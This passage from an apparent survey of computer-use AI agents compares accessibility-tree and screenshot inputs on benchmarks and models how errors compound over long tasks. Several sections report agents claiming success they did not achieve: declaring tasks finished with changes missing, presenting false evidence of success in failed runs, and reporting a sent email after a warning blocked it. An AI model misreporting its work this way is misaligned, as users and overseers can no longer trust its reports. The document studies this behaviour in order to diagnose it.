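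Code access probably shrinks the measured effect of each tool, because the model can often complete the task another way when one is missing. It can even use a shell to take a screenshot or query the accessibility service, so removing a tool doesn't necessarily remove the information. The 66.1% score is for the tree plus code and the 62.8% score is for screenshots plus code, so they don't show how the tree and screenshots would compare if the agent had to do everything through the interface.

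Small changes to the tools also affected the score. When Wang and colleagues replaced the screen tool's mouse and keyboard commands with a set modelled on Claude's, GPT-5.4 lost 2.0 points, nearly as much as it lost without the accessibility tool, while Claude Opus 5.5 gained 0.8. A model seems to work best with the command format it already knows, so an unfamiliar format can make a source of information appear less useful than it is.

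Four models also ran the same tasks with HCU and with Cua Driver. Both interfaces offer the accessibility tree, screenshots and code, so this test compares two hybrid designs rather than two sources of information.

| Model | Cua Driver | HCU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.7% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.7% | 67.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 67.9% | 74.7% |

All four models did better with HCU than with Cua Driver, including Claude, which rarely used the accessibility tree. Gemini's large gain came mainly from tasks it had failed to finish within 100 steps. It ran out of steps on 148 tasks with Cua Driver and 93 with HCU.

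On 29% to 31% of the tasks where the other three models used the screen tool, they used it only for screenshots and acted through the tree. Claude did this on one task out of 158. Removing the tree in an experiment therefore takes away GPT-5.4's main way of acting but almost nothing from Claude, so the result for one model may not hold for the other.

Wang and colleagues also tested HCU on OSWorld 2.0's longer tasks. With it, Claude Opus 5 earned 72.1% of the partial credit and completed 35.2% of the 108 tasks, compared with 68.3% and 31.4% in the official leaderboard's run. That is a gain of about four completed tasks, and the leaderboard's run cost about a quarter more. HCU ran inside Claude Code and had its shell and file tools, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the tree.

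### Good and poor accessibility data

If accessibility data is what makes such a system better, the benefit should be larger in programs that publish good data. *Tactile* reports a test of this on macOS, comparing OpenAI's Codex with and without Tactile on two groups of tasks. In one group, the important controls had useful accessibility data, and in the other, a critical step needed text recognition or vision.

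| Tasks | Codex | Codex with Tactile |
|---|---|---|
| Good accessibility data | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Limited accessibility data | 27.8% | 33.3% |
| All | 41.1% | 50.0% |

The gain was nearly twice as large where the data was good, but the second group was small. Its percentages fit 10 and 12 successes out of 36, so the 5.6-point gain may reflect just two additional successes. Tactile also adds several other things, including text recognition, new ways of acting and instructions to check results. The test shows that the whole package helped Codex, and helped more in well-labelled programs, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the accessibility tree.

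The researchers also tried Tactile with four agents on 96 tasks. The success rate rose from 38.5% to 50.0% for Codex, from 33.3% to 43.8% for Claude Code, from 33.3% to 40.6% for OpenCode and from 41.7% to 43.8% for Goose. These figures overstate Tactile's benefit because the researchers took the best result for each task from three settings: without Tactile, with Tactile available, and with an explicit instruction to use it. They compared this with the single result without Tactile, so the score could only stay the same or rise.

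Taking the best of three attempts raises a score even if the tool does nothing. Suppose an agent always solves 35 tasks out of 100, never solves 55, and solves each of the other ten half of the time. It will average 40 successes with one attempt per task, and about 44 if a task counts as solved when any of three attempts succeeds. *Tactile* describes its figures as an upper bound for this reason. Luck could easily explain Goose's gain of only two tasks in all, but Codex's gain of 11 is harder to explain that way.

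The percentages imply 74 tasks with good accessibility data and 22 with limited data. No agent gained more than one of the 22, even with the best of three settings.

### How far screenshots alone now go

Models that work from screenshots have improved greatly. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) copies the official results for the repaired version of OSWorld and records whether each agent used the accessibility tree or code. In July 2025, the best model that used neither was Claude Sonnet 4, at 43.9%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%, Claude Opus 5 83.4% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 80.7%. The students who tried the original tasks completed about 72% of them.

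An agent from the company Intelligence Indeed led the full list at 90.2%, using code but not the accessibility tree. The best entry that did use the tree was AutoGLM-OS-9B, a small model from August 2025, at 47.3%. A month later, its developers submitted a version without the tree, which scored 48.0%. An agent therefore doesn't need accessibility data to do well on this benchmark. We can't tell from these results whether the data would help the best models, because none of their developers submitted a version that used it.

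Agents have more room to improve on OSWorld 2.0. Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, listed Claude Fable 5.1 first in late November 2026, with 77.9% partial credit and 41.7% of tasks completed. Anthropic had changed some tasks and the grading for that run. OpenAI reported 72.6% partial credit for GPT-6 Astra on the tasks that can run offline, and Google reported 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on the same subset. Steel.dev doesn't mark which agents saw only screenshots, so we can't settle the question from its ranking either. With HCU, GPT-6 Astra earned 72.4% on the full set, close to the score OpenAI reported on the offline subset.

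OS-Omni is a cleaner test of vision. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, every agent received only screenshots and had to use the mouse, keyboard or touchscreen. On desktops, the instructions ruled out shell commands and scripting inside applications, the shortcuts that complicate HCU's results. The 300 tasks consist of 48 for each of six platforms and 12 that combine a desktop with an Android phone. People take an average of about 68 steps to complete a task.

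| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Average of the seven | 77.3% | 68.5% | 66.1% | 58.6% |

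All three models beat people on Linux, where a screenshot was evidently enough. The best model was 26 points behind people on macOS and 34 points behind on iOS. The tasks differ between platforms, but people found them about equally hard, so the tasks alone probably don't explain the drop. Shen and colleagues don't test the cause. The models may have been trained less on Apple's systems, since macOS and iOS tasks require Apple hardware and are harder to run in large numbers.

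Tactile's results suggest that accessibility data might help on macOS. On iOS, where the models did worst, Apple restricts access to the accessibility tree, so most agents could not use it.

The most common kinds of error included clicking on a neighbouring control, misreading a dense document, losing copied information, failing to save the result and acting before a dialog had closed. Shen and colleagues don't give the share of each. An agent can hit every button it aims at and still repeat or omit a step. In one task, an agent submitted the same bank transfer twice. In another, it made five travel bookings but duplicated one and left out another.

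OS-Omni can also run agents with the accessibility tree alone, or with the tree and screenshots together. Results for those settings on the same 300 tasks would be more useful than another set of screenshot-only scores.

### The case for vision first

Shen and colleagues chose screenshots because every platform can supply them, while accessibility data varies by system and application and may be missing. The same argument applies to products, because a company can train one model on screenshots and use it on a Windows laptop, an Android phone or a remote desktop that arrives only as a stream of images. It doesn't have to maintain a different tree reader for each system or wait for thousands of developers to label their buttons. In DailyDroid, an extreme case of relying on accessibility data, about a third of the tasks failed because the harness couldn't read the app's interface.

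Supporters of accessibility data accept this. *Tactile* describes vision as essential for canvases, video timelines and controls with misleading data. The disagreement is about what an agent should do when a program offers a named Send button with a press action. Ignoring that information makes the agent's input more uniform, which is useful for a benchmark that compares models across six platforms but less useful to somebody who wants an agent to work in one mail program. Even with uniform input, Gemini scored 95.8% on Linux and 18.8% on iOS.

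Zhang and colleagues recommend that phone agents try text before screenshots, because screenshots invade privacy more and, in their tests, added only a few completed tasks. They cite ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant, which had privileged access to the screen. Popular apps soon restricted it over security and privacy concerns, and ByteDance had to scale it back. An accessibility tree can also expose private information, because it contains the text of messages on the screen and sometimes text that isn't visible. But software can remove a password or a bank balance from text more easily than from an image.

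### The case for accessibility first

Accuracy used to be the main argument for starting with the accessibility tree. In 2024, using the tree more than doubled GPT-4o's success on OSWorld. In HCU's test two years later, it added 2.8 points. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, particularly because HCU's agent could use code, but models that point well have less to gain from being given the buttons' locations.

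GPT-5.4 took 14% fewer steps and 13% less time with the accessibility tool than without it, and cost about 11% less. Unlike a pair of coordinates, a reference to an element in the accessibility tree also lets the harness confirm which element it is before acting, and often read its new state afterwards.

Supporters of vision can reply that the savings are modest and come from a model that tends to use the tree. Claude Opus 5.5 relied on the screen tool and still scored higher than GPT-5.4, although differences between the models may explain that. Comparing the pixels around a target before a click catches many changes but can't detect a new row that looks identical in that area. Another screenshot can confirm most results, and in HCU's GIMP task it was more reliable than the tree.

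*Tactile* also argues that developers who want agents to work in their software would have a new reason to label its buttons, since an unnamed button is a problem for both blind people and agents that read the accessibility tree. This incentive largely disappears if the most popular agents need only pixels.

Wang and colleagues appeal to the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built around human knowledge. They argue that making an agent look at a screen and move a mouse builds in a human way of working, and that capable models should be free to use the computer's other channels. Given the choice, three of their four models did send most of their desktop calls through the accessibility tree. But the lesson can also support relying on screenshots, because programmers write the tree's labels and the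 rules that shorten it, and a model trained on enough screenshots may learn to do without both.

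## How errors multiply within a step and across a task

A task score combines the results of many steps, so two agents with the same score may fail for different reasons. Some arithmetic helps separate them, starting with a single step.

### One step

An agent that chooses from a candidate list presses the right button only if the list contains it, the model chooses it and the harness operates it correctly:

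step success = coverage × selection accuracy × execution reliability

Execution reliability counts only the steps where the model chose the right element, so the product is exactly the share of steps that succeed.

If coverage and selection accuracy are both 95% and execution reliability is 99%, step success is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.893. Out of 1,000 steps, the target is missing from the list in 50, the model chooses wrongly in about 48, and the harness fails to carry out the right choice in about 9. Direct coordinate prediction has no list, so the rate at which the predicted point lands on the right element replaces the first two factors and most of the third.

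### Fifteen steps

If a task has 15 steps, every one must succeed and the errors are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.893¹⁵, or 18%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns this calculation round to ask how long a task can be before success falls to a given level. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the length *H* at which the agent still has a chance *s* of finishing is:

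*H* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

An agent has an even chance of finishing a task when its length *H* is about 6 steps at 89.3% accuracy per step, 13 at 95%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long. Such accuracy matters for the newer benchmarks, since *OSWORLD 2.0* reports an average of more than 250 agent steps per task. An agent that could never correct a mistake would need 99.7% accuracy to finish half of the tasks of that length.

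### Random and persistent errors

Agents do correct some mistakes. Suppose the agent notices 80% of its errors and tries the step once more each time. If all errors are random, the second attempt has the same chance as the first:

0.893 + 0.107 × 0.8 × 0.893 = 0.970

Over 15 steps, this raises task success from 18% to 63%.

But a button that is missing from the accessibility tree will usually still be missing when the harness rereads it, so the retry can correct only a wrong choice or a failed action. When the target is in the list, the first attempt succeeds 0.95 × 0.99 = 94.05% of the time, and the retry raises this to 98.5%. The target is still in the list only 95% of the time, so step success is 0.95 × 0.985 = 0.936 and task success is only 37%.

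| Share of errors the agent notices | Task success, all errors random | Task success, coverage gaps persist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 18% |
| 50% | 40% | 29% |
| 80% | 63% | 37% |
| 100% | 84% | 44% |

A missing element and a slip of aim therefore have different effects even when they are equally common. Two agents might each fail on 5% of steps, one only because its list lacks the target and the other only because its aim slips at random. Both would score 95% on a test of single clicks and, without retries, finish 46% of 15-step tasks. With one retry after 80% of errors, the agent with unsteady aim would finish 83%, while the agent with the incomplete list would still finish 46%.

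This also affects which improvements help most. In the example where coverage gaps persist, raising coverage from 95% to 99% lifts task success from 37% to 69%, while the same improvement in selection accuracy lifts it only to 43%.

Some coverage gaps are temporary. If the harness read the page before it finished loading, a second reading may well include the missing button. Other kinds of error can repeat. A model that mistakes a paper-plane icon for "share" will probably do so again, and a harness that scales coordinates wrongly will miss by the same distance every time.

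### Clusters, harmless mistakes and other routes

In practice, errors cluster by application, but the 15-step calculation also assumes that they are spread evenly. Suppose the 5% of missing elements all belong to one application in 20, whose tree is empty, and each task stays within one application. Average coverage is still 95%. With the same retry as before, task success is now 76% instead of 37%, because 19 applications have no gaps, although every task in the twentieth fails.

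Some wrong clicks do no harm. They may open the same page as the intended target, as Yuan and colleagues found, or land on blank background and waste only one step.

An agent may also reach its goal without the missing element, for example by sending an email with a keyboard shortcut. If such alternatives replace half of the missing elements, effective coverage rises to 97.5% and task success in the example from 37% to 55%. Alternatives are common in OSWorld, where Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of tasks need only a terminal and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 booking a hotel room in OSWorld 2.0 by finding the website's internal programming interface and sending the reservation straight to it. The booking didn't depend on finding a button, though Steelman Labs, which is developing a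 rival kind of agent, regards this approach as a weakness.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested the multiplication model with agents that call programming interfaces instead of clicking. Its long tasks join up to 20 segments that the agents also attempted separately. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate segments, so if its errors were independent, it would complete 35% of the 20-segment chains. It completed 72.7%, about twice the predicted rate. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which checks only the final result and the earlier results that later segments depend on, so some intermediate mistakes don't lower the score. The rest may reflect real competence.

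### How one wrong click spoils the next steps

An error can also make later errors more likely. Suppose an agent means to open the draft budget but opens the final version, which looks almost the same. Every later screenshot shows the wrong file, while the agent's history records that it opened the draft. The agent may then find and press each button correctly but change figures in the wrong file. These later steps would look correct to an evaluator who saw them one at a time.

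*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence of this from repeated runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. With the model and task held constant, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the standard route if the previous call had. For a given average error rate, this clustering leaves more runs with no errors at all, but it makes a run that has gone wrong harder to save.

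Few things matter more over a long task than how often an agent recovers from its errors. The same paper sketches a model in which a run containing an error recovers with probability *r* at each step, or fails for good with probability *b*. If *r* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1, the run recovers from four errors in five, since *r* ÷ (*r* + *b*) = 0.8. If *r* falls to 0.1 and *b* stays the same, it recovers from only half.

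Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, studied whether agents can return to an earlier state. They replayed successful runs from OSWorld and Windows Agent Arena and kept those that succeeded every time. They then led the agent off course, gave it a chance to recover, and replayed the rest of the original run. They counted the recovery as successful if the task still succeeded. Comparing screenshots alone would have missed damage that doesn't show on screen, such as a changed configuration file.

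Agents rarely backtracked on their own. When Bang and colleagues gave them an explicit recovery procedure with a description of the state to restore, successful recoveries rose more than tenfold. A poor recovery, however, could take the run further off course.

They also restarted the model EvoCUA-32B from different points in tasks it had failed. Resuming one step before the error worked better than starting again, especially when the agent had few attempts. The 15-step example suggests why. If the error came at step 12, an agent that starts again has only a 29% chance of getting through the first 11 steps without another error. Resuming at step 12 avoids that risk.

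### When the agent believes it has finished

An agent won't retry after an error it doesn't notice. If it presses Send, misses the warning about an empty subject line and reports that the email was sent, the harness ends the run, even though the button may still be on the screen and another attempt might have worked.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) counted such endings among the failed runs of browser agents. In 1,454 runs, the agent declared the task finished with a required change missing, and its last reasoning contained a word such as "saved", "submitted" or "success". In another 433, it stopped too early without using any of those words. The keyword test is crude, but it doesn't affect the combined count of 1,887, because the agent chose to stop in both groups.

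*Failure as a Process* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding agents that work from the command line. Of the successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error, so errors alone didn't determine whether a run failed. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent presented false evidence of success, starting when the task could no longer be rescued. A report of success late in a troubled run therefore needs checking against the saved file or the sent message.

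### Nine subgoals in a row

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured progress within a task. Its benchmark has 305 Linux tasks with an average of 9.2 subgoals each, and the agent must complete earlier subgoals before it can attempt later ones. Human annotators labelled every step of a set of runs, which took 5 to 20 hours per task. GPT-5.6-Sol's judgements matched the human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, and the model then judged the benchmark runs.

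Two versions of the multiplication model give very different predictions here. In the first, subgoals succeed independently, so the share of tasks completed should be the subgoal success rate raised to the power of 9.2. In the second, each run stops at its first failure, so all later subgoals fail too. The last column below shows how many subgoals each model should complete, given the constant success rate that would produce its task score over nine subgoals.

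| Model | Subgoals completed | Tasks completed | Tasks predicted, independent subgoals | Subgoals predicted, runs stop at first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 75.7% | 24% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 93.1% | 74.8% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.9% | 59.0% | 3% | 75% |
| Minimax M3 | 52.5% | 28.9% | under 1% | 53% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 42.7% | 16.7% | under 1% | 42% |

The assumption that subgoals succeed or fail independently is badly wrong for every model. Assuming instead that a run stops at its first failure fits three of the five models almost exactly, so multiplying probabilities can work if each one is the chance of completing a subgoal once the earlier ones are done. For Claude Opus 5, that chance is about 97%. GPT-5.6-Sol completed more subgoals than the stop-at-first-failure assumption predicts. Its failed runs may have broken down nearer the end, or it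 may have missed a subgoal and carried on. Gemini's failed runs seem to have broken down earlier.

Multiplying the success rates of single actions gives far too low an estimate of how often an agent completes a task. Claude Opus 5 took 76 steps per task, and 86.5% of the steps aimed at a feasible subgoal made progress. If every step without progress had made the task fail, it would have finished about one task in 60,000. Most of those steps must therefore be harmless, such as an extra check, or mistakes the agent recovers from.

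Misclicks were common only in weaker models. Clicks made progress 92.5% of the time for Claude Opus 4.8 and 86.9% for GPT-5.6-Sol, but 41.9% for Kimi K3 and 39.0% for Minimax M3. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Minimax M3 repeatedly missed the X while trying to close a window. Minimax M3 needed 21 steps for each subgoal it completed, compared with about five for GPT-5.6-Sol. It took an average of 64 steps on each feasible subgoal it never completed.

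Better pointing doesn't necessarily produce more finished tasks. Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the share of clicks that made progress rose from 86.3% to 92.5%, and the share of drags and pointer movements that did so rose from 41.0% to 74.3%. Task success rose by just one percentage point, from 76.7% to 77.7%, but the average number of steps fell from 99 to 67. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pointing. Still, one would expect these results if Opus 4.7 was already recovering from most of its pointing errors and better aim mainly reduced the steps spent on recovery.

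### The same task again

Repeated runs can show whether failures are random or persistent. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran each agent three times on every OSWorld task. If all tasks were equally hard and the runs were independent, the share of tasks solved in all three runs would be the average success rate cubed.

| Model | Average success | Three out of three, predicted | Three out of three, observed |
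|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 35% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 19% | 45.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 13% | 35.7% |

The agents were far more consistent than the simple model predicts, because they tended to solve the same tasks each time and fail the same ones. In a longer series with GPT-5, the agent solved about 36% of tasks in all ten runs and failed about 22% in all ten. It solved the remaining 42% in some runs but not others, so chance still played a large part.

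Retries helped much less than they would have if failures were independent. When GPT-5 could retry up to five times but was told only that it had failed, its average success rate rose from 57.6% to 64.5%, whereas six independent attempts would have raised it above 99%. With feedback on what had gone wrong, the average rose to 73.0%.

Ambiguous instructions, like missing elements, caused persistent errors. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the scoring script would check, GPT-5's average rose to 68.1% without any retries. An agent that keeps interpreting an ambiguous request in the same reasonable but unwanted way will fail every time, however well it finds the buttons. If a user is available, the agent could avoid this kind of error by asking what they meant.

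Removing the randomness from the models' output helped two small models, OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5, solve more tasks three times out of three, but a Qwen model solved fewer. Claude's result fell from 61.2% to 55.7% when the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs. Repeated failures and repeated successes in an identical virtual machine may therefore both be less persistent on real computers.

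### Wasted steps

The length of a task isn't fixed either, because mistakes add steps. For *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) had two computer science students work out the actions needed for all 369 OSWorld tasks and then carry them out to confirm that each task passed. The average number of actions per task ranged from 4.6 in GIMP to 13.6 in LibreOffice Calc, so the 15-step example is long for that benchmark.

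OSWorld-Human compared the published runs of 16 agents with human-written lists of the steps each task requires. Even the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. One of the paper's scores gives less credit for a successful task the more steps the agent took, so an agent that uses twice the necessary steps earns half. UI-TARS-1.5 dropped from a 42.5% success rate to 23.7% on this score, falling behind Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, which dropped from 41.4% to 28.2%.

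At the error rates in the example, repeating failed steps would explain only part of this. An agent that is 89.3% accurate and retries until it succeeds would need 1.12 attempts per step on average. For that average to reach 1.4, accuracy would have to be about 71%. The agents probably also explored the wrong menus, undid earlier work and took roundabout routes, but Abhyankar and colleagues don't give separate figures for these.

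The choice of input also changes the number of steps. In one GIMP task, adding the accessibility tree to the screenshot cut the agent's steps from 49 to 17. In a LibreOffice Calc task, it raised them from 14 to the limit of 50, and adding set-of-marks brought them down to 10. One task per application is only anecdotal evidence, but a method that makes each step slightly more accurate could still do worse overall if it needs many more steps. Late mistakes also waste more time, because the history grows and later steps can take three times as long as early ones.

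### Missing commands and missing buttons

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of persistent gaps. Graphical and command-line agents attempted the same 440 tasks in 18 applications, with the same starting states and final checks. The graphical agents saw screenshots and used the mouse and keyboard. The command-line agents could change an application only through a prepared set of commands, called skills, and could not edit the output files directly. A missing skill, like a button missing from a candidate list, won't appear when the agent tries again.

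GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of the tasks through the graphical interface. GPT-5.5, working in Codex with the original skills, passed 48.2%. The researchers labelled 80 failed runs from each agent and attributed 93.8% of the command-line failures to missing or faulty skills. They then repaired the skills using the final checks as a guide, and the pass rate rose to 69.3%.

Those 21 points are an upper limit, because the repairs targeted the checks that decided the score. Success rose from 22.4% to 81.6% on knowledge-management tasks but fell from 47.2% to 41.7% on spreadsheets. Even with a suitable command for every check, the agent failed about three tasks in ten, so missing commands were only one cause of failure.

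It was not a strict ceiling either. The agent passed 48.2% of the tasks, even though the original skills could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks and a task passed only if all its checks did. The agent probably made some partly faulty skills work or found other permitted commands. The study supports the distinction between persistent and random errors, but it has no success rates for single steps, so it cannot be used to test whether those rates multiply across a task.

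Zhou and colleagues attributed 38.7% of the graphical agent's failures to errors in finding controls and 61.3% to errors in carrying out the sequence of operations. Some agents completed a plausible sequence and reported success without checking that the file existed. When the researchers added step-by-step instructions with menu paths and save commands to 176 tasks, average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but success rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one more task.

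### A small agent with no way back

An agent that never recovers from errors is the most likely to follow the plain multiplication model. *HobbyLM* (Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan, 2026) describes such an agent, built on a 500-million-parameter model that reads the Windows accessibility tree and never sees the screen. The agent names its target by label and type, such as the "Send" button, and picks from 12 kinds of action.

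The model's input holds 2,048 tokens, which is too few for 58% of trees with 100 elements. The harness therefore keeps at most 45 elements, listing interactive controls first. If the needed button is 46th, the model can't choose it, and repeating the step will produce the same shortened list.

On unseen examples from real application trees, the model's action exactly matched the reference 78.4% of the time. If every mismatch caused the task to fail, the model would complete about 30% of five-step tasks and 3% of 15-step tasks. The true figures could be higher because some mismatches are harmless. For example, when told to "give it a minute", the model waited 60 seconds, while the reference answer was 7. The figures could also be lower because the researchers discarded training actions whose target wasn't in the tree. If they built the test the same way, it would do little to measure how often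 targets are missing.

Ganesan and colleagues report that errors compound over long goals and that the agent has no way to recover from a wrong step. This is consistent with the multiplication model, but they don't give success rates for whole tasks, so the model's numbers remain untested.

### Finding the cause of a failure

With records of each step like those described in *Tactile*, a developer can find out which factor failed by going through these questions in order and stopping at the first "no":

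| Question | What to inspect | Fault if the answer is no | Would a plain retry help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the target in the observation? | Raw tree, detector output, screenshot | Coverage gap | Only if the screen was still loading |
| Did it survive filtering? | Raw data beside the list sent to the model | Filter too strict | Rarely |
| Did the model choose it? | Model's answer and stated intention | Wrong choice or wrong plan | Sometimes |
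| Did the action reach it? | Click position, element under it, action log | Failed execution | Often |
| Did the agent verify the result? | Screen and saved data afterwards | False belief of success | No, because the agent won't try |

For an agent that predicts coordinates directly, the second question becomes whether the target was still legible after the harness shrank the screenshot.

In the example of the email without a subject, the Send button was in the accessibility tree and in the list of options, the model chose it, and the harness pressed it. A warning then opened, but the agent reported that the message had been sent. Since all four steps had worked, a better detector or more accurate clicking would not have helped, and the agent needed to look at the screen again before reporting.

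The developer should examine this way the step where the agent first started working on the wrong thing and never corrected it, which often comes before the last step. With the two budget files, the run may end with an error while saving, but it went wrong when the agent opened the final version.

Rerunning that step several times from the same starting state shows whether the fault persists. A random slip that happens 5% of the time has about a one in three million chance of happening five times in a row, so five straight failures almost certainly have a lasting cause. The next test is to repair only that fault, for example by adding the missing button to the list by hand, and let the agent continue. If the run then fails somewhere else, the task had a second obstacle, as many tasks in UFO2's failure tally probably did.

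Counting faults across many steps gives the three factors in the formula, but the count should include what happened on the retry. In the worked example, missing elements cause 47% of failures on the first attempt but 78% of those that remain after one retry.
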